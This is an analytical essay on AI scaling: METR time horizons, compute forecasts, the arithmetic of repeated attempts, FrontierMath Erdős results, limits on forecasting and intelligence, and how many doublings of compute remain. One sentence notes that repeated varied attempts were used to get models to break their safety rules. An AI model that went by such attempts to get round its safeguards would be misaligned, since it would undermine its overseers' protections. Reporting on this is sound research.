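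Time horizons also kept rising, until the tests could no longer measure them reliably. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, introduced its version of the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). In January 2026 METR put GPT-5's horizon at 214 minutes, meaning the model completes tasks of that length about half the time. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March, reached at least 16 hours. That would be more than two doublings in about seven months, although METR corrected its method in between, which lowered some recent values by up to a fifth. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so its figures can't show whether progress slowed later in the year.

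Horizons might also be growing because more is spent on each task. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* found moderate evidence that the cost per hour of human work replaced was rising exponentially at the frontier. An analysis from Redwood Research found instead that, for tasks at successive models' horizons, the AI's cost had not increased relative to the cost of paying a human for the same task. Even with spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, horizons doubled about every three months. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that a longer task needs more tokens, much as a longer job needs more hours of human work. A rising cost per task is therefore a sign of diminishing returns only if it grows faster than the task's length.

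None of these measures shows how much compute a step in ability takes, because AI companies don't publish how much they used for their closed 2026 models. An Epoch AI reply to readers of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* also says that compute data are limited for closed models, especially recent ones. Estimates based on the table of model families vary widely. At 15 ECI points per tenfold increase in size, Astra's 17 points over GPT-5 would correspond to about 14 times more training compute, and at 5 points, to about 2,500 times more. A 2,500-fold increase in 13 months is hardly credible, so if large models gain only 5 points per tenfold increase, most of the improvement came from better methods, RL or longer reasoning.

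The choice of tests also introduces bias. RL works best where a computer can check the answer, and developers concentrate on skills they care about. Ord suspects that this has made benchmarks less representative of other abilities. Ho and colleagues found mild specialisation in Claude models, which did better at programming than their general ability implied and worse on a test that uses images.

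### A trillion times more compute

Before most of these measurements existed, forecasters had to imagine what much more compute would do. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who studied when advanced AI might arrive, published a thought experiment, *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (an OOM is an order of magnitude). In it, a "Compute Fairy" makes all computers a trillion times faster in 2016, and researchers have until the end of 2020 to use them. They have only the ideas of that period, but OpenAI can train a model with 10^35 FLOP instead of the roughly 10^23 used for GPT-3. The increase is just under 40 doublings, at the upper end of what Gwern's "few dozen" might mean.

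Kokotajlo described five projects that might fit the budget. The first was a game-playing network the size of a human brain, trained on tens of thousands of video games and the text of the internet. The second was "GPT-7", which would call on copies of itself to break a task into parts, use tools such as a search engine and save notes for later use. The third would evolve artificial creatures in a virtual world, the fourth would simulate and refine millions of engineering designs, and the fifth would simulate human brains neuron by neuron.

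The question was whether any of this would produce "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Kokotajlo put the probability at 90%. He would have said 99% based on his own reasoning alone, but lowered it to allow for unknown problems and other people's views. Ajeya Cotra, whose forecasting model inspired the exercise, had a median estimate near 10^35 FLOP, which implies a probability of about 50%.

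Kokotajlo expected GPT-7 to have about a quarter of GPT-3's loss. That is almost exactly what the OpenAI formula gives for the 10^11-fold increase in compute he assigned to it, since 10^(−0.054 × 11) is 0.25. Loss could not fall that far if it had a floor above a quarter of GPT-3's loss. The forecast also extended the formula far beyond the range in which OpenAI's researchers trusted it. His evolution project would have had to be a million times more efficient than nature, because Cotra estimated that repeating evolution would take 10^41 FLOP.

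Developers have used only a small part of the fairy's gift of twelve orders of magnitude more compute. Ord puts the pre-training of leading models around 2025 at about 10^25 FLOP, and says that OpenAI used ten times more for GPT-4.5. That is about a thousand times GPT-3's compute, or three orders of magnitude. If the largest 2026 model, whose compute is unpublished, used a hundred times more again, the total would be five orders of magnitude, or about 17 doublings.

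The thought experiment held algorithms fixed, so the gains from better ones have to be added. If they cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year, as *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* assumes, six years of progress would add almost three orders of magnitude. On these rough assumptions, effective compute has risen since GPT-3 by six to eight of the twelve orders of magnitude in the thought experiment. With that increase, language models have gone from basic programming to completing software tasks that take a person at least 16 hours. They also now use tools, divide up work and keep notes much as Kokotajlo imagined for GPT-7, with between a million and a hundred million times less training compute on these figures.

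Neither his 90% nor Cotra's 50% has been tested yet, because the world has not gone through anything like another industrial revolution. Both figures are for the full 10^35 FLOP, and another four to six orders of magnitude in effective compute would still be 13 to 20 doublings.

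## Whether more time and more attempts can replace a better mind

Someone with a thousand times more compute can use it to run an AI faster, to run more copies of it, or to train a better one. A thousandfold gain in speed lets the AI finish a year's work in under nine hours. A thousand copies can try a thousand approaches at once. Neither speed nor extra copies can give the AI an ability it would still lack with unlimited time, but better training might. The value of the extra compute therefore depends partly on how far speed and extra copies can make up for a less capable AI.

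### Three thought experiments

Speed alone could matter a great deal. In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vinge (1993) imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the guards. In one week of the guards' time, the prisoner would have about 19,000 years to plan an escape. Vinge called such a mind "weakly superhuman" because it differs from a human mind only in speed.

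Vernor Vinge thought "strong superhumanity" would be profoundly different from a human mind running faster. To illustrate, he imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. At a million times normal speed, those thousand years would take about nine hours.

This assumes that the dog's mind keeps the same design and that experience can't supply what it lacks. Vinge gave no evidence, but the answer he expected is plausible. The world's hundreds of millions of dogs live through a thousand dog-years every few minutes and have produced no science. But dogs can't pass on much of what they learn, so this is evidence about many short lives rather than one very long one. Humans did get from identifying plants to quantum physics without becoming a new species. A commenter on *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* attributes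 this to many generations of building on earlier knowledge, a growing population and new observations. How much time and numbers can achieve evidently depends on the kind of mind.

Gwern uses the example of an ant to distinguish what is possible in principle from what is feasible. A Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited time and memory, can carry out any computation that any other computer can. Some people argue that humans can do the same, so they can think anything an AI can. Gwern replies that an ant with galaxies of notebooks and billions of years could perhaps understand human civilisation, but no such ant will ever exist. Even if one did, the understanding would be in the notebooks rather than in the ant, and someone would have had to set the ant up to use them well.

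The ant, unlike the dog, has a suitable procedure and lacks only time and memory. Thirty doublings turn one year into a billion years, so a few dozen doublings would provide enough time. But turning one notebook into a galaxy's mass of notebooks would take about 140 doublings.

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, holds that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that any other being could. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, he argues that human brains can run any program, so hardware limits people only in speed and memory. If someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. Deutsch guesses that even an ape's brain could run a human mind's program, if anyone could install it, because people use only part of their memory at a time. On this view,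 the fast dog fails because it has the wrong program, and no program could surpass a human's by as much as a human's surpasses a dog's.

Patel doubted that people could expand their speed and memory so easily. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* made a stronger objection, that only a machine with infinite memory is truly universal. Nobody can wipe and reload a human brain, and its finite memory limits the kinds of theories a person can consider.

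A person could in principle run a language model by hand, but a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 billion operations to produce one token. At one operation every ten seconds, without sleep, that would take about 44,000 years. Deutsch would answer that the person could use a computer, but then the computer would do nearly all the calculation. His argument applies more readily to an AI, because engineers can add to its memory and replace its program. The argument still doesn't determine how much speed and memory a given insight would take.

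### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose an AI has a chance p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, and something can reliably recognise a correct solution. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt has an independent probability p of success, the average number of attempts needed is 1/p. If p is 1%, 69 attempts give an even chance of at least one success, 100 give 63%, and 459 give 99%.

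If the chance of success p falls tenfold with each level of difficulty, the number of attempts needed grows exponentially, rising tenfold per level, as with the combination lock. A better mind can make p fall more slowly. If p only halves with each level, a millionfold increase in attempts is enough for about 20 more levels instead of six. If both minds always succeed at level zero, a problem at level ten would take the weaker mind ten billion attempts on average and the better mind about a thousand.

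Time can help much more than independent attempts if the AI can check its work along the way. Suppose a proof has ten steps and the AI has a 10% chance of getting each one right. If it can check only the finished proof, it needs about ten billion attempts. If it can check each step before going on, it needs about ten attempts per step, or 100 short attempts in all. Science has progressed partly by keeping results that passed a test and building on them.

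More attempts don't help if each one has no chance of succeeding. They also help little without a reliable way to check the answers. Suppose the right answer turns up once in 10,000 attempts and a checker wrongly accepts one wrong answer in 1,000. The checker will accept about ten wrong answers for each right one, however many attempts the AI makes. As problems get harder and right answers rarer, the checker has to become more reliable.

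### Repeated attempts by language models

In *Large Language Monkeys*, an early large experiment, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had language models attempt mathematics and programming problems up to 10,000 times each and measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults to repair, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt per problem and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt.

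The model left 44% of the faults unrepaired after 250 attempts at each. If its chance of success had been 15.9% per attempt on every fault, 20 attempts would have repaired about 97% of them. The faults differed greatly in difficulty, so the average success rate was a poor guide to how much repeated attempts would help.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examines the resulting pattern. The chance of failing at any one problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts, yet Brown and colleagues' results across whole sets of problems follow a power law:

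−ln(coverage) ≈ a · k^(−b),

where a and b are constants. Other researchers found the same pattern when they repeatedly tried to get models to break their safety rules, using varied text, images and audio.

A spread of difficulties can produce this law, because the easy problems are solved early and only the hard ones remain for later attempts. If values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), so each tenfold increase in attempts leaves about a tenth as many problems unsolved. If the set contains more nearly impossible problems, the same increase might only halve the number unsolved.

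Brown and colleagues also found that more attempts could make up for some of a model's weakness. Five attempts per fault with the DeepSeek model repaired 29.6% of the faults for $10.80 in total, while one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet repaired 26.7% for $51. Plotted against the logarithm of the number of attempts, the coverage curves for models from the same family had similar shapes but different positions, so a weaker model could roughly match a better one in its family by making some multiple of the attempts. With equal inference compute, a small Llama 3 model beat one almost nine times its size on school mathematics, but the larger model was nearly always the better choice in programming contests.

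None of the eight Pythia models solved a single contest problem in 10,000 attempts, perhaps because their training data contained less code. Their chance of success per attempt, p, may not have been exactly zero, but it was too low for 10,000 attempts to help.

Having no way to check answers had a similar effect. On a set of mathematics problems, a small Llama 3 model found the right answer at least once for 82.9% of problems with 100 attempts and 98.4% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues then had to pick one answer per problem without knowing which was right, so they tried taking the most common answer and having another AI model score the answers. Even with the better method, the share of problems answered correctly rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. Majority voting is limited because if a model gives one wrong answer half the time and the right answer 30% of the time, more votes make the wrong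 answer more likely to win.

### Open problems in mathematics

By 2025, AI companies were using much more inference compute on each attempt, but a second attempt could still help. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 hardest FrontierMath problems in each of two runs, and eight different problems across both runs.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, September 2026) set a harder test. It used 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August. A human solution to any of them would have merited a paper in a leading journal. The AI had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs, so the experiment had almost exactly the reliable check that the formula assumes.

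Each of five models made one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets. Across all attempts, it solved five:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
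| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 other problems | unsolved | 0 of 172 | none |

The benchmark run produced two solutions for about $20,000, or $10,000 each. All the attempts together produced five and cost more than $220,000. Eleven times the spending therefore brought two and a half times as many solutions, and the three additional ones cost nearly $70,000 each. These figures are only a rough guide to the returns, because the later attempts varied in budget and set-up.

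Astra's chances of success differed sharply between problems. It succeeded in all ten attempts at problems 74 and 126, and in none of 172 attempts at the 56 others. If each of those 172 attempts had a 1.7% chance of success, all of them would fail only 5% of the time, so the average chance was probably lower. Repeating the same kind of attempt would therefore be an expensive way to solve more of these problems. Longer attempts may have helped with problem 1, which dates from 1931, since both of its solutions cost more than the $300 limit.

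The results may understate Astra's ability, since it could have found a valid argument and failed to put it into Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mostly because Lean's library lacked a result that the 18-page proof could cite.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that mathematicians and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from a collection that OpenAI had produced with an unreleased model and published that month. Astra had not solved 12 of the 17 in Epoch AI's tests, and it must have attempted at least five of those 12 repeatedly. This suggests that a better system can quickly solve problems that a weaker one fails to solve in many attempts. The comparison isn't controlled,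 though, because the newer model may also have made many attempts and didn't have to work within the same limits.

OpenAI reported that each result took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro compute. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* adds that the company posed about 4,000 problems and obtained 372 families of related results, fewer than one for every ten problems.

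Only about 42% of the main results came with a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that, the day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Even in mathematics, then, producing possible answers can be much faster than checking them.

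### Chaos and the forecast horizon

Extra attempts can't answer some questions, because the answers can't be obtained. A system is chaotic if tiny differences in its present state grow into large differences later. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* argues that such systems would limit even an AI a thousand times smarter than people, because the AI wouldn't know the world's exact state either.

If the initial error in a forecast is e₀ and it doubles every T days, the error after t days is e₀ · 2^(t/T). The forecast remains useful until the error reaches some tolerable size E, which happens after

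t = T · log₂(E/e₀) days.

Suppose that errors in a temperature forecast double every two days. If the initial error is 0.1 degrees and the user can tolerate 3.2 degrees, the error can double five times, so the forecast is useful for ten days. Making the initial measurements a thousand times more accurate extends this to about 30 days, and a million times more accurate to about 50.

More compute would improve weather forecasts less than better measurement would. Weather models divide the atmosphere into a grid, and halving both the time step and the grid spacing in all three dimensions takes 16 times as much compute. A thousand times as much compute therefore makes the grid about 5.6 times finer. Even if the initial error shrank in the same proportion, the forecast would gain only five days, and the error couldn't shrink that much without new instruments to supply readings for the finer grid.

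The true limit may be stricter. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large storms. Suppose an error's last doubling took two days, the one before it one day, the one before that half a day, and so on. All the doublings together would take less than four days, however small the initial error.

*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* puts the limit of weather forecasting at three days without giving a source. Thompson and colleagues found small errors in recent three-day temperature forecasts, so that limit is too pessimistic. An agent can also do without a long forecast if it can intervene. A thermostat keeps a room's temperature steady without predicting the weather. Gwern quotes a paraphrase of the mathematician John von Neumann: "All processes that are unstable we shall control." But control requires access to the process and enough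 power to change its course.

### Irreducible error

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar argument about social events. In a passage that Noahpinion quotes, they write that AI can far outperform humans, as it did in chess, at relatively few real-world tasks. Many other tasks have a high "irreducible error" because the events are partly random, and trained people are already close to the limit this puts on accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not forecast events such as elections meaningfully better than trained humans, especially teams with simple automated tools.

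The Brier score, for example, is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and no available information could make the forecast more certain. A perfect forecaster would say 70% and score 0.21 on average. A person who says 60% would average 0.22, so no amount of intelligence could improve on the person's score by more than 0.01.

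How much of the error is irreducible depends on what the forecaster can find out. An election in which the favorite has a 70% chance of winning, judging from public polls, may be more predictable to someone with better data. A small improvement in score can also be valuable. If a bet that pays $1 sells for 60 cents and has a 70% chance of winning, the buyer earns 17% on average. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore stronger as a claim about the accuracy of predictions than as a claim about what a slightly more accurate predictor could gain.

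### Data and slow experiments

An AI also needs facts it can't work out by reasoning. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* compares it to a brilliant person who grows up in a rainforest and becomes very good at identifying plants but doesn't discover quantum physics. The post argues that books and the internet already contain most of what people have learned, so recording everyone's daily life would add little. Simulations are only as good as the assumptions people build into them, so new knowledge has to come from experiments, which take time.

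Speed, number and quality have different effects on such work. Suppose that one of 1,024 compounds kills a bacterium and that each test takes a week. A laboratory that tests them one by one will take almost ten years on average, however fast its staff think. If 1,024 laboratories test one compound each, they will take one week. A researcher who realises that she can test a mixture of half the remaining compounds each week will need only ten weeks in one laboratory, provided that the compounds don't interfere with each other. Better thinking can therefore replace some experiments, but not all of them.

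The post concludes that AI probably has an upper limit near a very intelligent person who knows everything humans know, but its argument doesn't establish that limit. A commenter objected that estimates of how much data AI needs apply to particular learning methods, and that better methods exist, since humans learn from far less data than language models do. The author replied that evolution may have built much of this ability into the brain. Reinforcement learning also eases the shortage of data in mathematics and programming. The shortage should matter most in fields such as medicine, where the only reliable check may be a trial lasting years.

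### Whether intelligence has an upper bound

In March 2026 the AI researcher François Chollet argued that intelligence has a limit, describing it as "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound" (quoted in Noahpinion). He compared increasing it to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller, because once a ball is nearly spherical, further improvement makes little difference. He acknowledged that individual humans haven't quite reached the bound and that machines will have advantages in speed, working memory and recall. But he thought people could mostly get the same advantages from external tools.

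Noah Smith, the economist who writes Noahpinion, points out that if intelligence is the ability to extract information from data, even an infinitely advanced mind can't extract more than the data contain. This makes a limit plausible, but it doesn't show that humans are near it. If people extract half of the useful information, a perfect mind would extract twice as much, and if they extract 1%, a hundred times as much. Chollet's posts, as Smith quotes them, contain no estimate of this share. There are also reasons to doubt that evolution brought us close to the limit. The commenter on *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* mentions that neurons fire at most about a hundred times a second and that a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal.

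Smith takes Chollet's idea seriously but argues that machines could still transform the economy even if Chollet is right. People can build more data centres and robots, but they can't easily increase the number of human workers. Machines can also collect knowledge that no single person has. Smith's example is the German company Zeiss, which makes mirrors so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre. He thinks rivals can't copy them because making them takes countless small techniques spread among Zeiss's employees. An AI with data from sensors and cameras throughout a factory could find such techniques without being more intelligent than a person. Many of its suggestions would fail, though, and each would need a test on the production line.

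Smith also suggests that nature may follow "cloud laws", regularities too complicated for people to grasp or explain but simple enough for a machine to use. His main evidence is language, which linguists never reduced to simple rules but AI models now handle fluently. He argues that if other subjects are like this, Chollet is wrong to think groups of people with ordinary tools could keep up, because they would have to divide each pattern into pieces small enough to explain to one another. One success doesn't show how common such laws are, and language is an unusually favourable case because people had already written trillions of words.

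## How many more doublings of compute can be had

An agent can get more compute from more chips and the electricity to run them, more energy-efficient chips, longer calculations, and algorithms that need fewer operations. These gains multiply, so the doublings from each source add up. For example, four times as many chips (two doublings), each twice as fast (one doubling), give eight times the compute (three doublings).

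### All the world's electricity

The largest AI data centre in November 2026 was the one Anthropic uses at New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the site's computing hardware can draw about 1,037 megawatts (MW). The city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Colossus 2, in Memphis, was the second largest, at 946 MW.

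The world used 31,779 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Argus Media's *Solar surge halts fossil generation rise* (2026). That averages about 3.6 million MW, or 3,500 times New Carlisle's capacity. A developer that took all of it would gain 11.8 doublings with today's chips, or about 11.5 after allowing for cooling. This is enough for Gwern's "thousands" of times more compute but not for "millions". The millionfold increase in training that Ord considered infeasible would take another eight doublings.

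A tenth of the world's electricity would still provide most of these doublings (8.5). Data centres of all kinds already use 788 terawatt-hours a year, or about 2.5% of the total, according to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source of new energy in 2025* (2026). But total demand grows slowly. It rose by 2.8% in 2025, and at that rate it would take 25 years to double.

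Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that, in the much longer run, solar power on Earth could increase the economy's energy supply about 3,000 times, or 11.6 doublings. Capturing all the sun's energy in space would multiply the supply by another billion, adding 30 doublings. This self-described rough research note sets aside regulation and other human constraints, so its figures are physical limits rather than forecasts.

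### Money, construction and chips

Construction plans allow far less growth in the next few years. The largest planned site that Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in 2028, little more than one doubling above New Carlisle. The increase in computing capacity is similar. Colossus 2 now has the most, equivalent to about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Meta's Hyperion should have the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028, which is 1.3 doublings more. Gigawatt-scale sites take about two years to build, so a developer that wants a much larger one by then has little time left to start.

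A developer could also combine many sites. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s for AI by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Using all of them for one project would give 3.7 doublings over Colossus 2. The five AI developers with the most compute together probably had less than half of the world's total.

Money would run out at about the same point as electricity. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that Colossus 2 will cost $58 billion when complete, with a capacity of 1.8 million H100-equivalents. Worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world economic output. At the same prices, a year of that spending would buy 17 completed copies of Colossus 2, or 4.4 doublings over Colossus 2's present capacity. The world's entire output for a year would buy about 11 doublings.

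The growth rates show which of these limits developers are approaching. All but the last row come from Epoch AI.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train leading language models, since 2020 | 5 times | 5 months |
| Cost of training them | 3.5 times | 7 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 times | 9 months |
| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49 times | 1.7 years |
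| World electricity demand, 2025 | 1.028 times | 25 years |

Training compute has grown faster than the supply of chips. This can continue only while leading developers can take a larger share of that supply or devote more of their own compute to training. In one of Epoch AI's illustrations, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute, and their compute quadruples every year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world total.

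To quadruple its output of compute every year, the industry would need spending to grow 2.7-fold annually, even if performance per dollar kept improving by 49% a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, annual spending would reach about $140 trillion in 2032, more than the world economy now produces in a year. Epoch AI concludes that such growth would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth. It does not expect progress to stop suddenly, because the stock of chips would keep growing for years even if spending stayed constant.

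An earlier calculation proved fairly accurate. In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) examined the finding that the compute in the largest AI experiments was doubling every 3.5 months. He estimated that the largest experiment had cost about $10 million. At that pace, the cost would pass $20 billion, roughly the annual research budget of a large technology company, in about four years, and $200 billion, or 1% of US economic output, in five or six. He concluded that the trend could last at most another 3.5 to 10 years without a drastic change in the economy.

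The trend did slow, but growth continued. AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 DeepMind experiment Carey started from, used about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10^26, according to Epoch AI. Compute therefore grew about 3,000 times in nearly eight years, doubling every eight months. Doubling every 3.5 months would have increased it about 100 million times.

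### Energy per operation

More efficient chips can perform more operations with the same electricity. In the short run this saves little money. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) calculated that an H100 sold for about $30,000 and used about $3,000 of electricity in five years. But electricity would become the main expense if chips got much cheaper. If the H100 were free, a dollar would buy only eleven times as much compute, or about 3.5 doublings, because the electricity would still cost $3,000.

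CMOS is the technology used in nearly all present-day processors. A CMOS chip works by charging and discharging tiny transistors and the wires between them, and it loses most of that energy as heat. Ho and colleagues calculate the energy lost in the wires for each operation as

E = C · L · N · V²,

where C is the electrical capacitance per metre of wire, L is the average length of a wire, N is the number of wires charged and V is the voltage. Halving the voltage cuts this energy to a quarter. Today's chips run at roughly 0.7 volts, and Ho and colleagues consider values down to 0.1. Below that, the difference between a transistor's "on" and "off" currents becomes so small that correcting the errors would probably cancel the saving.

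"Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors" estimates that CMOS chips could eventually perform 2.9 × 10^14 operations per joule at 16-bit precision, compared with the H100's 1.4 × 10^12. That is a 207-fold improvement, or 7.7 doublings. The estimate's standard deviation is a factor of five either way, so the one-standard-deviation range is about 5 to 10 doublings. The efficiency of graphics processors has doubled about every 2.7 years, so chipmakers have probably used up one and a half of these doublings since the H100 came out in 2022. At that pace, the other six would take until the early 2040s.

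Other technologies could go further, but physics sets a limit for any computer that erases information. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit releases heat of at least

E = k_B · T · ln 2,

where k_B is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At 300 K, about room temperature, this is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules, so one joule can erase at most about 3.5 × 10^20 bits.

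An ordinary operation erases bits because its output contains less information than its inputs. For example, adding two 8-bit numbers to get one 8-bit result discards about 8 bits. Forethought assumes that each operation erases 10 bits, which gives a limit of about 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. It estimates that today's chips perform about 10^13 operations per joule, which leaves room for an improvement of about 3 million times, or 21.5 doublings.

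This estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that a chip could work at exactly Landauer's limit. Ho and colleagues think that storing a bit reliably takes 10 to 100 times the minimum energy. If a chip loses all that energy with each erasure, 15 to 18 doublings remain. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle use less energy than Landauer's limit, but it would require a very different chip design.

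### Longer runs and the value of waiting

A tenfold longer run would add 3.3 doublings, but Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, show why a developer in a race would usually not choose one. Suppose that a run has to finish by a deadline T, and that the compute available per month grows as e^(gS) with the starting date S. A run that starts at S delivers compute in proportion to

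e^(gS) · (T − S).

Starting later makes the first factor larger and the second smaller. Setting the derivative to zero gives a best run length of T − S = 1/g, so the run should be shorter when the technology improves faster.

In an updated calculation, Epoch AI assumes that better algorithms multiply effective compute by 3 each year and better hardware by 1.35. Together they multiply it by 4.05, so g = ln 4.05 ≈ 1.4 and the best run lasts 0.72 years, or 8.6 months. A developer with 30 months until its deadline would get about three and a half times as much effective compute by waiting 21.4 months and then training for 8.6 as by starting immediately and training for all 30.

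Training runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year and should reach the best length around May 2027, although Epoch AI's 90% interval is August 2025 to September 2029. On that trend, longer runs offer less than one more doubling of compute. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, training compute would grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year instead of five.

The case for short runs depends on continued progress in algorithms and hardware. If algorithms stopped improving and hardware kept improving at 32% a year, the rate Sevilla and colleagues used, the best run length would be 3.6 years. If chips also reached their physical limits, a developer would gain nothing by waiting to start a run and could let it continue for as long as the result was worth having. So developers can get the 3.3 doublings from a tenfold longer run mainly after the other sources of doublings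 have run out.

### Better algorithms

The savings from better algorithms are harder to measure. Sevilla and colleagues used a study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed for the same result fell 44-fold over seven years, or about 1.7 times a year (0.8 doublings a year). They noted that some kinds of progress had since been faster. Epoch AI's newer estimate is 3 times a year, or 1.6 doublings, with a 90% interval of 2 to 6 times, or 1 to 2.6 doublings. Over ten years, the ends of that interval differ by a factor of about 59,000.

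Estimates also differ in what they measure. Some measure how much less compute developers need to match a result already achieved. This catch-up progress can be very fast, partly because a small model can be trained on a larger one's answers. The leading developer has no larger model to learn from, so its algorithms may be improving much more slowly.

The compute saved by a new method may also depend on how much compute a developer uses. Suppose that an old method's loss falls as C^−0.05 and a new method's as C^−0.055, where C is compute, and that the two perform equally well with 10^20 FLOP. With 10^23 FLOP, the new method matches the old one with twice as much compute, and with 10^26 FLOP, it matches the old one with four times as much. The saving doubles over that thousandfold increase in compute, although neither method has changed. In such a case, part of what looks like algorithmic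 progress comes from using more compute, and would slow down if developers stopped increasing the amount they use.

To estimate the ultimate limit, Forethought compares AI training with human learning. It estimates that a lifetime of human learning takes the equivalent of 10^24 FLOP, and that training a future model it calls GPT-6 would take 10^29. Matching the brain's efficiency would reduce training compute by five orders of magnitude. Forethought adds another four to ten because people spend little of their lives in focused study and because biology constrained the brain's design. The midpoint of the total is 12 orders of magnitude, or 40 doublings.

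Both numbers in the comparison with the brain are very uncertain. Forethought extrapolated the 10^29 FLOP figure from earlier GPT models, and it is 200 times the compute of the largest known training run. Estimates of the brain's computing power vary even more. Those Carey cites range from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 FLOP per second, with a median of 10^18. Eighteen years at the median rate comes to about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, slightly more than Grok 4's training used. If we compare those two numbers instead, the gap of five orders of magnitude disappears, and only the improvements beyond the brain remain, which Forethought puts at 13 to 33 doublings.

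### Low and high totals

The table adds the sources together. The totals are arithmetic based on the estimates above, not a published forecast.

| Source | Low estimate, in doublings | High estimate, in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| More chips and electricity | 4 (a year of AI spending at the 2026 level) | 12 (all the electricity the world now uses) |
| More efficient chips | 4 (low end for CMOS, minus recent progress) | 18 (ten times Landauer's minimum energy) |
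| Longer runs | 0 | 3 (a run ten times longer) |
| Better algorithms | 5 (five years at 2 times a year) | 40 (Forethought's midpoint) |
| Total | 13 | 73 |
| Total without better algorithms | 8 | 33 |

The low total multiplies effective compute by about 8,000, and the high one by about 10^22. Forethought's total for Earth-based energy is 23 orders of magnitude, or 76 doublings. It allows for far more solar power than the high estimate here, but it starts from all the electricity AI uses now, which is much more than the single data centre used as the starting point here.

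"A few dozen doublings", taken as 24 to 36, is well above the low total and well below the high one. But Gwern argued that an agent could use more compute even without better algorithms, and hardware and time alone provide only 8 to 33 doublings. CMOS chips at Ho and colleagues' central estimate, all the world's electricity and a tenfold longer run would together provide about 21 doublings, a two-millionfold increase. "Millions of times" more compute is therefore just within reach of present chip technology, but only if no electricity is left for other uses.

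At a more plausible scale, most of the doublings would have to come from algorithms. A project with a year of today's AI spending and all six remaining doublings of CMOS efficiency would have about 10 doublings. To reach two dozen, it would need another 14 from algorithms, which would take about nine years if they kept improving threefold a year.

Each past GPT generation took about 6.6 doublings of pre-training compute. At that rate, the 8 to 33 doublings from hardware and time would be enough for between one and five more generations.

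## Whether each improvement helps to pay for the next

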